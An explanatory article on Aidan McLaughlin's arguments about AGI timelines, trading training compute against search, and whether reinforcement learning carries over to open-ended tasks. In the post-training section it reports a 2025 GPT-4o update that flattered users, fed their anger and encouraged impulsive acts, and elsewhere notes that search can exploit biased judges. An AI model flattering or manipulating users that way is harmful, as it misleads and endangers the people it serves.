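# Aidan McLaughlin on AGI timelines, scaling and the path to general AI

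## Who Aidan McLaughlin is and what the argument is about

Aidan McLaughlin is a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI. Since 2024, first as the head of a small company and then at OpenAI, he has argued publicly about which use of computing power leads to general AI, and how soon. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can train a larger model, train an existing one further through trial and reward, or let a finished model think longer before it answers, and McLaughlin has held strong opinions on all three.

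General AI here means artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster is using. McLaughlin's own terms also vary. McLaughlin's *AI Search* (2024) opens with "ASI", artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In *The problem with OpenAI's o1 reasoners* (November 2024), McLaughlin never uses the word AGI and instead forecasts "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because that definition depends on AI's effects, it could include a system that is still worse than people at many things, but it would exclude an AGI that never left the laboratory.

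The background to the argument is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay quote its central claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers like to build their own expertise into a program, but a cruder program that uses more computation repeatedly does better. Sutton singled out two general methods, search and learning. Someone who accepts the lesson still has to decide how much computation to devote to each, and McLaughlin's argument is roughly about that choice. His essay on search is titled "AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson".

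### From chess to OpenAI

McLaughlin says he worked anonymously with the team behind Leela Chess Zero from 2018 to 2020, testing the chess program and working on the structure of its neural networks. Leela started with only the rules of chess, played against itself billions of times, and won the TCEC, a world championship for chess programs, in 2019 and 2020.

McLaughlin came away from this believing in larger networks. In 2018, as he recalled in *AI Search*, he and others on the team noticed that larger networks beat smaller ones position for position. The larger ones also seemed to look several moves ahead, although nobody had programmed them to. The team then raced to train its biggest network yet, partly on friends' graphics cards, and lost to Stockfish, a rival with better search. The essay's case for longer thinking starts from that defeat.

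Chess also made McLaughlin an admirer of reinforcement learning, though this is easy to miss in his later criticism. His complaints in *The problem with OpenAI's o1 reasoners* come from disappointment. He wrote in that essay that a single knight sacrifice by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela's builders modelled their own, made him want to research AI. When he was younger, he daydreamed about training agents for algebra, investment analysis and the mobile game Clash Royale.

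By November 2024 McLaughlin was chief executive of Topology. His page describes the Topology Research Corporation as the operator of an AGI-themed "long-only" investment fund, meaning one that buys assets and does not bet on their price falling. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin on model naming chaos* (2025), an unofficial summary of an interview of 1 April 2025, he had also been a founder building on OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls a model. He thought the sneering label "wrapper", for a product built on someone else's model, had scared developers away from good businesses. He writes as a customer in his essays, comparing models by price as well as by score. With Uppuluri and two other co-authors, he also made a test, described in *AidanBench*, that scores language models on the new ideas they produce in answer to open-ended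 questions. They found only a weak correlation with existing benchmarks.

McLaughlin joined OpenAI sometime between November 2024 and April 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. In November 2024 he was still signing as Topology's chief executive and guessing from outside at how OpenAI trained its models. On 1 April 2025 he gave the interview as an OpenAI model designer. The latest evidence that he still works there is his page as it stood in June 2026, which lists his job as research on reinforcement learning and GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 as models he helped train.

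### What the computing power pays for

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that "Paris" gets a higher probability next time. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them help it predict text. The resulting model still only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because exam papers list one question after another.

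Scaling laws are measured regularities in how the prediction error falls as the model, its data or its training compute grows. In the simplest form,

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts 11 percent from what remains. Fuller versions treat model size and data separately and add a floor below which the error cannot go. The curve is smooth enough for a company to estimate the result of a training run before paying for it, which is much of its appeal. But the law concerns prediction error. What a drop of 11 percent is worth to somebody who wants business advice, or a good poem, does not follow from the formula, and people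 who agree on the curve can disagree completely about whether a bigger model is worth building.

Post-training turns the text predictor into something that answers people. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of OpenAI's account, the company combines supervised fine-tuning, in which humans teach the model what good responses look like, with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for desirable behaviour. Changes to these rewards can have unintended effects. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered its users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, as the company acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added reward signals based on users' feedback, and these may have overpowered the existing safeguards. By changing the rewards late in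 training, OpenAI had changed how the model behaved with millions of people without building a new one from scratch.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method rather than a stage of training, though in language models it is mostly used in post-training. The learner tries something and becomes more likely to repeat it if it earns a reward. Leela's reward was the result of the game. A language model might be rewarded for correctly solving an arithmetic problem with a known answer. It writes out a hundred attempts at 17 × 24, and training strengthens the habits behind the attempts that end in 408. Nobody has to supply the steps, so the model can in principle find methods that no person has written down. For that reason, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* rates RL's potential for superhuman performance well above that of pretraining on human text. A "reasoner", such as OpenAI's o1, is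 a language model that has learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear how well gains from this kind of training carry over to new domains.

All of this happens before anyone uses the model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a question, and a developer or user can increase it without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that answers some questions quickly and reasons longer about others. The newsletter Smol AI reported a more striking case. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, got a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to beat one with 70 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by having the small one search through possible answers. The extra inference compute made up for a more than twentyfold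 difference in size. Readers at the time worried about whether others could reproduce the result and whether it would hold outside mathematics, a fair worry since mathematical answers are unusually easy to check.

*o1 a technical primer* says that the older scaling laws describe how more training compute improves predictions, while the newer ones describe how more inference compute improves decisions. It concluded that o1 had removed "one of the last hard barriers to AGI". In November 2024, McLaughlin was far less impressed by the same model.

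Continual learning would let a model make lasting improvements from experience after release, which none of these does. Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant on Monday that her firm books refunds in an unusual way. The assistant can follow the rule for the rest of that conversation, but the conversation does not change the model's parameters. In a new conversation on Tuesday, it makes the old mistake again unless some software has saved a note and added it to the model's input. A human trainee would have learned the rule, and after a year would have learned several hundred more that nobody wrote down. Li's *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson* quotes a September 2025 interview in which Sutton himself made this point, saying that large language models learn from training data and that this is "not learning from experience".

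Not everyone counts learning on the job as a missing piece. When the investor Stephanie Zhan interviewed Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, she listed the ingredients of progress as pretraining, post-training and reasoning. Sequoia Capital titled the interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. If the title is right, what remains is mostly scale and engineering, and AGI could come soon. If AGI also needs a way of learning on the job that nobody yet has, its date depends on an invention that scaling curves can't predict.

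McLaughlin's present work bears directly on this argument. His page says he is interested in scaling "post-training and human feedback to pre-training compute scale", which means using as much computation to shape a model through rewards and people's judgements as to have it read. No program can mark a eulogy the way it can mark a sum, but a person can still say which of two eulogies is better, so human feedback may be a way to extend RL to such work. McLaughlin does not put it that way on his page, but the idea fits what bothered him about reasoners in 2024.

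### Two essays and a trail of posts

McLaughlin's two 2024 essays contain full arguments, with premises that a reader can check and predictions that can turn out to be wrong. The later record of his views is mostly short posts on X (formerly Twitter). Many of these posts are jokes, and they survive mainly where other people quoted them.

The text of the essays is fairly reliable. McLaughlin published the one on reasoners on a personal website, and Indie Hackers reprinted it under his byline with a few cuts, including a phrase about AlphaZero's "daring tactics". A forum post, *The problem with reasoners by Aidan McLaughin*, copied out its main claims but misspelled his name. The essay on search is also on a personal page, and the *‘AI chess’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists it as McLaughlin's, from 2024.

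McLaughlin's posts are harder to trace than his essays. Smol AI, a daily digest of discussion among AI researchers, tagged his account in more than a dozen issues between August 2024 and August 2025, but it usually blends many people's comments without saying who said what. An August 2024 issue, for example, mentions a new benchmark called "big_model_smell" that measures creativity and reliability. McLaughlin has claimed to have coined "big model smell", a half-joking name for a quality that some large models have and benchmarks miss, so the item very likely comes from him, but the issue doesn't include what he wrote about it. In a November 2024 essay, he described his own Twitter feed as "incredibly bullish on model scaling", which at least confirms the enthusiasm of his earlier posts.

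A post can mislead even when its wording and date are certain. During the flattery episode of April 2025, McLaughlin announced on X that OpenAI had shipped a first fix, and blamed "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the post and compared the old and new instructions; the old ones did tell the model to match the user's tone. But in a fuller explanation a few days later, OpenAI attributed much of the problem to the reward signals used in training. McLaughlin had posted quickly and probably sincerely, but he had identified the smaller part of the cause. He also shares his views on where AI is heading in posts, usually with no official report to correct them.

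McLaughlin's access to information has also changed since the essays. In November 2024 he could only infer how o1 worked, and wrote that "nobody outside of OpenAI knows for sure". People inside had known for more than a year. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results on training reasoning models to mid-2023, in an internal project called RLSlow. Outsiders in late 2024 could therefore judge reasoners only by the products OpenAI had chosen to release, but after moving to OpenAI, McLaughlin could see work that was not yet public.

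He could also say less about it. TBPN Digest reports that in the April 2025 interview, McLaughlin cited an existing post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, to confirm that OpenAI meant to simplify its line-up of models. He spoke freely about whether the welfare of AI models deserves attention, but for himself and not for the company. So if he didn't mention a method after the spring of 2025, that is poor evidence that he doubted it.

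An OpenAI researcher has a financial interest in the company's success, and one who works on RL also has a professional interest in RL. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both talked of selling shares to the public within a year or two, which would bring their employees large payouts. The article did not name McLaughlin. He may also have had a financial stake in the outcome in 2024, if Topology's fund was already running then, but he still published an attack on the most exciting product of the year, which counts in favour of the essays. If a later post on X sounds more hopeful about RL than he did in November 2024, a single line rarely shows whether the cause was what he had seen at OpenAI or simply the fact that he worked there.

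## The case for letting models think longer

In mid-2024, McLaughlin argued in *AI Search* that language models lacked the search ability that had won the chess engine Stockfish its title back. He bases the argument on Stockfish's defeat of Leela's largest network, which he attributes to the fact that "Stockfish had better search." Leela had taken the title from Stockfish only a year earlier, when Stockfish still relied on chess knowledge that its programmers had written into the code.

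McLaughlin used "search" to mean "the ability to think for longer". If search helped a language model as much as it had helped the chess engine Stockfish, a laboratory could let its existing model work on one hard question for hours and get an answer as good as it had expected from a much larger future model. He asked whether the world had to "wait for a 2030 supercluster to cure cancer". He also asked whether laboratories could start automating AI research immediately, which would be more valuable because any better method a model found would improve later models.

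### What chess supports

The case for letting models think longer starts from Sutton's pairing of search with learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the example of the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in computer Go twenty years later, though the Go programs also used self-play to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. By 2024 the language-model companies had taken up learning on an enormous scale but had done much less with search, and McLaughlin was drawing attention to that neglect.

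Sutton doubts that language models clearly illustrate the bitter lesson. Rogers (2026) quotes him calling them a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Leela learned chess by playing against itself, whereas a language model starts from what people have written. Search might let such a model go beyond those sources, or it might only find more of what they already contain.

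A chess program searches by playing out possible moves on an internal board. Suppose White can capture a pawn. The program tries each reply, finds one that wins White's queen, and rejects the capture. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and uses the value function to score the position it has reached. Then it works backwards to the present move, assuming each side will play its best move. A deeper search finds consequences that appear later, and a better value function scores the positions where the search stops more accurately.

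Like AlphaZero, Leela used a network to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and it searched a tree of moves around those suggestions. Leela and Stockfish both relied on search in their 2019 and 2020 matches, so those matches did not test learning against search. Leela ran a large, slow network on comparatively few positions, while Stockfish ran a crude, quick evaluation on vastly more.

McLaughlin's explanation fits Stockfish's first recovery. Stockfish retook the TCEC title in the summer of 2020 while still using its hand-written evaluation. But that August its developers added NNUE, a small neural network for scoring positions, using an idea from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). In a Hacker News thread, the commenter adw describes this as the end of a long retreat by human experts. Automatic tuning had already adjusted the numbers in Stockfish's evaluation, AlphaZero then did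 without a human-designed evaluation, and Stockfish adopted a learned one. By 2021 the developers were training the network partly on positions that Leela had evaluated.

So Stockfish stayed on top by combining very fast search with a compact learned evaluation, partly learned from Leela. This leaves McLaughlin with the narrower claim that, when the time per move is fixed, a smaller network with more search can beat a larger network with less. That is still a serious warning to a company whose only plan is to build a larger network.

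### What a longer answer costs

McLaughlin's companion note, *Search vs Training*, considers how much training a given amount of search is worth. It mentions an "observed 10 × to 15 × training to search compute ratio", which almost certainly refers to a pair of numbers from Jones (2021) rather than a range. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied how much compute they used in training and how much they could use during play. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times more compute during play.

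The fifteen and the ten are multiples of very different amounts, so the larger number doesn't by itself make training the better buy. A developer pays a large sum once for training and a small sum for each search. McLaughlin does allow in his note that scaling may be "more generally efficient than search". Jones's explanation for the trade is that search has to improve only the result in the current case, while training has to improve results in all the cases the program might meet.

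To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose a model took 10^25 operations to train and uses 10^15 for an ordinary answer. Its owner can get the same improvement from ten times the training or fifteen times the search.

Extra cost of training, once: 10^26 − 10^25 = 9 × 10^25

Extra cost of search, per answer: 15 × 10^15 − 10^15 = 1.4 × 10^16

Break-even: (9 × 10^25) / (1.4 × 10^16) ≈ 6.4 billion answers

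A chatbot with a hundred million daily users who each ask ten questions reaches the break-even point in about a week, so its owner should train the larger model. A drug company with a thousand hard questions would spend 1.4 × 10^19 extra operations on search, less than a six-millionth of what the extra training requires. This calculation ignores that the larger model needs more computation to run. If each of its ordinary answers took three times as much, the break-even point would rise to only 7.5 billion questions.

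At the same rate, matching a model several generations ahead, with a thousand times the training, would take 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, times as much search. An answer that used to cost one cent would then cost about $34, which is absurd for a chatbot but negligible for a cancer researcher. The estimate is least reliable at this scale, because Jones measured the rate on a small board game with fixed rules, and it may not hold for prose or over so large an increase.

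McLaughlin did not expect search to make large models unnecessary. In his note, he predicted a "Jevons paradox for intelligence", named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, people who get better answers may want models to think even longer. He recalled always setting the engine's search to maximum when preparing for chess tournaments, even though its reasoning was already beyond any human's understanding after three seconds. He wrote that if every ChatGPT user suddenly wanted ten times more compute per question, it might make sense for OpenAI to train a model ten times larger.

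That agrees with Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which concludes that spending on the two should be roughly equal. Jones's rate leads to almost the same place. Let T be the training compute, s the search compute per answer and N the number of answers. For a fixed quality of answer, s is proportional to T^(−1.18), because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total, T + N·s, is then smallest when

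N·s = T / 1.18

so the compute for answering comes to about 85 percent of the compute for training. When N is small, the cheapest mix is a smaller model that thinks for a long time about each question.

The note adds that a larger model is slow to train, while search can start today. McLaughlin suggests that a system that stored its answers, or kept learning from them, might bring the ratio nearer to one to one, since it would not have to repeat the same search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did something like this during training. In Web Directions' interview summary *Eric Jang*, the AI researcher Eric Jang says that tree search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and that the network improved with each round of search by learning from those moves.

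### Telling good answers from bad

Readers on Hacker News immediately criticized the value function. *The Bitter-Er Lesson*, a blog's digest of the discussion, quotes the commenter mxwsn, who wrote that search works only as well as its value function and that "today, value functions are incredibly domain-specific". Mxwsn knew of little or no evidence that anyone could build one that generalizes to new domains. The digest mistakenly attributes this argument to McLaughlin, though it is the main objection to his essay.

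Extra attempts help only if something can tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt. With a hundred independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Without any way to tell which attempts are correct, the model has to pick one at random, and the chance is still 1 percent. Now suppose the checker wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred. A hundred attempts will produce, on average, about one correct answer and one wrong answer that passes, so an approved answer is right only about half the time. More attempts won't improve those odds.

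*AI Search* draws on chess, where the rules provide a way to check the result. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that nobody minds if a chess program finds a strange way to win, because the rules are airtight. A company that wants better reports has to define a good report and then measure the interactions that go into producing one. A search can exploit any gap in that definition. A judge that slightly prefers confident prose will do little harm when it compares two drafts, but the winner among ten thousand may be the most confident draft rather than the most accurate.

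The digest records other doubts, which seem weaker. One is that language branches far more than chess. A chess position has perhaps 35 legal moves, so ten moves give about 3 × 10^15 sequences, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments could in principle write 10^50 sequences of ten. But a trained model gives most of those sequences almost no probability, much as Leela's network passes over most legal moves. A commenter called skulk objected that the search that produced the human brain took billions of years and far more computation than people will ever have. But McLaughlin proposed to start from a model that had already learned a great deal, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a search that started from nothing.

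Mxwsn's objection applies more strongly to McLaughlin's example of cancer drugs than to his example of AI research. AI researchers can often test a proposed change to training on a small model and measure the prediction error within hours, but a proposed cancer drug needs years of trials in patients, however long a model has thought about it. *Search vs Training* makes a much more modest promise than the opening of *AI Search*. It claims only "quicker intelligence in narrow domains", which mxwsn could accept.

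### What o1 confirmed

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company's charts showed the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that the compute axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before.

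The gain was about as large as the step in the worked example. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times more training compute to match reasoning models on GPQA (a set of hard science questions), MATH and a mock AIME. Part of the gain came from the extra training that taught the models to use the time. Still, thinking longer did stand in for a larger training run within months of McLaughlin saying it could.

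Others expected this too. According to *Reasoning is not search*, the success of search in AlphaGo and Leela led some people to hope for similar success in language models, and rumours about an OpenAI system called Q* prompted several papers on combining search with language models. A screenshot in *AI Search* is dated 4 November 2024, so McLaughlin probably edited the essay after o1 appeared, and hindsight may have influenced its present wording.

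Stockfish lays out alternative moves, scores the positions they lead to with one value function, and compares the results. o1, as OpenAI presented it, instead writes a single long chain of thought, with no separate program to list or score alternatives. Partway through a geometry problem, it may write that a length has come out negative, so an assumption must be wrong, and go back. It does this because training rewarded chains that ended in correct answers, and chains in which the model catches its mistakes end that way more often. Jang's interview covers why tree search is hard to apply to something as open-ended as language. It also covers credit assignment, a difficulty with training on long chains. When a chain of a thousand sentences ends in the right answer, it is hard to tell which sentences helped.

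McLaughlin defined search loosely, as thinking for longer. That definition includes o1, and by it he was right. His chess analogy held up less well. The Hugging Face experiment with the small Llama model came closer than o1 to what Stockfish does.

O1 also avoided mxwsn's objection without fully resolving it. A reasoning model can answer questions without a separate value function, but during training something had to mark its answers right or wrong, and OpenAI had relied on tasks where that was easy. By November McLaughlin was making this complaint himself.

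His question about automating AI research now has at least a partial answer. Current AI systems can propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, read the result and try again on problems such as speeding up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip), according to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*. The article reports a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, on what superhuman scientific discovery would take. Its diagnosis, close to mxwsn's, is that researchers know how to search for anything they can measure but do not yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. They can easily time a kernel, but finding out whether a new idea about learning was worthwhile may take years of other people's work.

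## Whether reinforcement learning carries over to tasks without clear answers

McLaughlin's complaint about o1 starts from a guess about how OpenAI trained it. In his November 2024 essay, which also circulates as *The Problem with Reasoners*, he supposed that the company took a language model such as GPT-4, gathered a large set of questions with known answers, and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. In this setup, each step of reasoning is an action, the text so far is the observation, and the reward depends on whether the solution is correct.

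Training of this kind needs many problems whose answers can be checked. McLaughlin's examples of these "domains with easy verification" were Python code, which either runs or doesn't; Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs; and past school exams. OpenAI hoped that a model trained in these domains would also reason better about everything else, but McLaughlin thought that "o1-style reasoners do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training."

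He had been thinking about this problem since high school, when he wondered how to train an agent to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grade could serve as the reward, "but then you'd never surpass your teacher". In chess, the result of the game can show that a move was good even if no human understands it. Philosophy has no such result, and acknowledged breakthroughs are too rare to train on. The argument slightly overstates the limit, since a teacher can often recognise a good essay that she couldn't have written herself. But her grades can't show which of two essays is better when both are beyond her understanding.

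McLaughlin was therefore claiming both that practice on mathematics won't teach a model philosophy and that nobody knows how to train it on philosophy directly. If both are true, then, as he predicted, better reasoners alone would not take AI beyond GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy papers, social trends and feedback on essays.

### The evidence he had

McLaughlin's best evidence was OpenAI's own comparison, in which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on personal writing and no better on editing text, at six times the price. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the comparison was cleaner than McLaughlin realised, because the two products differed mainly in their later training.

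McLaughlin writes in his essay that he found o1-preview excellent on unfamiliar tasks. He attributed this to its size, guessing from the price that it was OpenAI's largest model since the original GPT-4. If it was no larger than GPT-4o, its later training is probably the better explanation, and his experience is a small piece of evidence for transfer.

On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, o1-mini scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. But o1-mini was the smaller of OpenAI's two reasoning models, and small models may do badly on such a test for reasons unrelated to RL. McLaughlin didn't have the same model's score from before RL, so he couldn't show that RL caused the poor result.

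McLaughlin also asked DeepSeek's r1, a reasoner, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary model told to think step by step, for a haiku about the singularity. He couldn't tell from their reasoning which was the reasoner. He added that r1 got the syllable count wrong in every line. That is true of its draft, but the last line of the finished poem, "Future echoes, vast", has the correct five. Claude's poem has the right number of syllables in every line. One poem from each model is very little evidence, and syllables are easy to count, so r1's mistakes have little to do with whether RL can teach literary judgement.

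Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on post-training, told McLaughlin that in his own RL runs, "normal evaluations have totally tanked" by a certain point in training. This suggests that RL can damage other abilities. But Lambert was describing a model partway through training, and a developer can train it further before release.

McLaughlin's last complaint was that reasoners stopped thinking too soon. The chess engine Stockfish can study a position for ten seconds or for months, but the longest o1 chains of thought he saw were about 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, and most were closer to 1,000. OpenAI's reasoning team agreed this was a problem and told him more RL would fix it. He replied that more RL might produce "a model that only does math". It would also mean waiting for a new model, which longer thinking was supposed to avoid.

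OpenAI released GPT-5 less than a year after o1 and, according to SemiAnalysis, didn't need a new base model to do so. A LessWrong commenter who largely agreed with McLaughlin conceded in January 2025 that o3 did more than mathematics.

### Whether mathematics practice helps elsewhere

The best direct test of transfer came the next summer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than twenty open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. They then ran a controlled experiment on copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL, rewarding correct answers, and trained others to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

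The RL copy's average in mathematics rose from 27.7 to 53.8 percent. Its coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 and its score on a planning test from 10.7 to 65.4, though its training included neither. On four tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, its average rose from 45.7 to 53.2, while the average of the copy that imitated complete chains of thought fell to 21.1. So the failures among published models may come more from imitation than from RL.

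This is evidence against McLaughlin's flat statement, but it is weaker for the tasks he cared about. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the four tests that need little reasoning, the result is 29 percent. Most of that comes from the conversation test, where the base model scored only 10 percent and the RL copy 28.2. Without that test, the result is about 5 percent. The base model, a raw text predictor, may have scored badly only because it hadn't learned to answer questions in the expected way, and RL of any kind might correct that. The score for following instructions barely moved, from 69.2 to 70.0, and none of the tests involved writing an essay or giving business advice.

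Hu and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to McLaughlin's. They found that gains from RL carry over inconsistently and can vanish in domains that require a different pattern of reasoning. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI, goes further. In a December 2025 Latent Space interview, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, he argues that RL doesn't generalise beyond the tasks used in training, so developers have to include economically useful tasks in training.

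Behaviour seems to carry over to new domains more easily than skill does. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits during RL on realistic scenarios improved its models' behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in domains outside the training. But a model can become more honest about medicine without learning more medicine, so these results don't show that skill carries over too.

Variety of training may also matter. The LessWrong commenter said that RL systems trained on narrow data often break when anything changes, but can suddenly generalise once the data are diverse enough. Someone who appears to be McLaughlin replied asking for examples. If the commenter is right, a test on a model trained only on mathematics will understate what a laboratory can get from training on hundreds of different tasks.

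There is also some doubt about how much RL adds even within mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5 percent of attempts and problem B on 2 percent, and RL raises A to 60 percent but lowers B to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30 percent and the base model 3.5 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

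Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding reasoning they could already produce. That counts against the hope that reasoners would discover new ideas as AlphaZero did, and it gives McLaughlin a reason to want better base models. But a manager who asks for a strategy has no answer key for picking the one good plan out of 128, so a better first attempt is very useful to her even if RL added no new ability.

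The result may also depend on the kind of RL. Yue and colleagues, who tested open models, thought that longer training or practice at acting over many turns might go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned order of tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### A judge instead of an answer key

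The LessWrong post that quoted McLaughlin's claims also included a reply that doesn't depend on transfer. According to the reply, training needs only a judge that is slightly better than the model's own guesses. A model could learn the way a person does when writing an essay, by trying a few sentences, keeping the one that seems best and gradually getting better at producing such sentences, even though nobody ever proves that the choice was right.

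If a judge picks the better of two drafts only 55 percent of the time, training can still pick up that tendency over many pairs, as long as the judge's mistakes are random. A consistent bias toward, say, confident prose doesn't average out. The reply is right that the judge needn't be perfect, but "slightly better" is too weak a condition because the kind of mistakes the judge makes also matters.

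Researchers have since tried this on many open-ended tasks, usually with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model marked each point as met or unmet, and the reward was

r = (sum of the weights of all points met) / (sum of all positive weights)

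Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines, 2 for plain language, and −4 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but recommends the drug scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3.

Training with cheap judges worked nearly as well as with expensive ones. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 after training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge and 0.46 with the expensive Grok 4.20. Averaged over all the tasks, training with Gemma achieved 95 percent of the available improvement. Three leading language models assigned these scores, so the scores may reflect biases the models share, although two human experts checked fifty of one model's verdicts and found no errors.

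On the hard medical questions, the Gemma judge's agreement with the three leading models was 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement. Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well, yet models trained with it as the judge ended up worse than before training. In some runs it was judging its own answers, and a model may be especially likely to miss faults that it also makes. Plesner and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the results show that two judges with similar overall accuracy can have very different effects on training.

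Judges have also improved performance on tasks closer to the ones McLaughlin named. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers trained small models to think before replying and scored the replies with a reward model, which predicts how good people would find them. The models scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat tests than models given ordinary training from human feedback, and 1 to 3 points higher on other tasks, including creative writing. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies rubric rewards to feedback on essays, one of McLaughlin's examples.

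*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tests the method on fiction. Judges preferred a 4-billion-parameter model's writing after RL to its earlier writing in 73.9 percent of comparisons. Its win rate against a 14-billion-parameter model without this training rose from 1.8 to 27.9 percent. The larger model still won most of the time, which fits McLaughlin's preference for larger models.

With no answer key to grade against, the model judges also differed on how much the small model had improved. On another writing test, its rating rose by 577 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge and by 105 when Claude 4.5 Opus was. If those points work as they do in chess, GPT-5.2 would choose the new version over the old one about 97 percent of the time and Claude about 65 percent.

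In these experiments a language model supplies the reward, and it may be a poor judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard model judges score expert human writing too low and favor fluent model prose, so training on their scores would make a model write worse. The paper instead trains the reward on published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles, so that these score above current models' work. On the resulting scale, human texts scored 10.0, the untrained model 2.8 and the trained model 8.2. This reward is better, but because it is built on the best existing writing, it still doesn't show how to reward philosophy better than any yet written.

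Epoch AI is more hopeful about RL in philosophy than McLaughlin was. It argues that RL may work wherever readers can recognise quality, since philosophers widely regard Paul Grice's 1975 argument in *Logic and Conversation* as strong although nobody can formally verify it. But Epoch doubts that most valuable work meets this condition. A video editor's judgement, for example, is hard to find in text and expensive to assess one cut at a time.

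Together, these results weaken McLaughlin's claim about direct training more than his claim about transfer. Models have improved at open-ended tasks mostly because researchers found ways to reward good performance on them.

### What more reinforcement learning costs

Training on more kinds of task also takes more computing power, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning (RL) uses that power inefficiently in language models. In pretraining, a model learns from every word, but in RL it may write thousands of words and learn only whether the result was right or wrong. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that the shift to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

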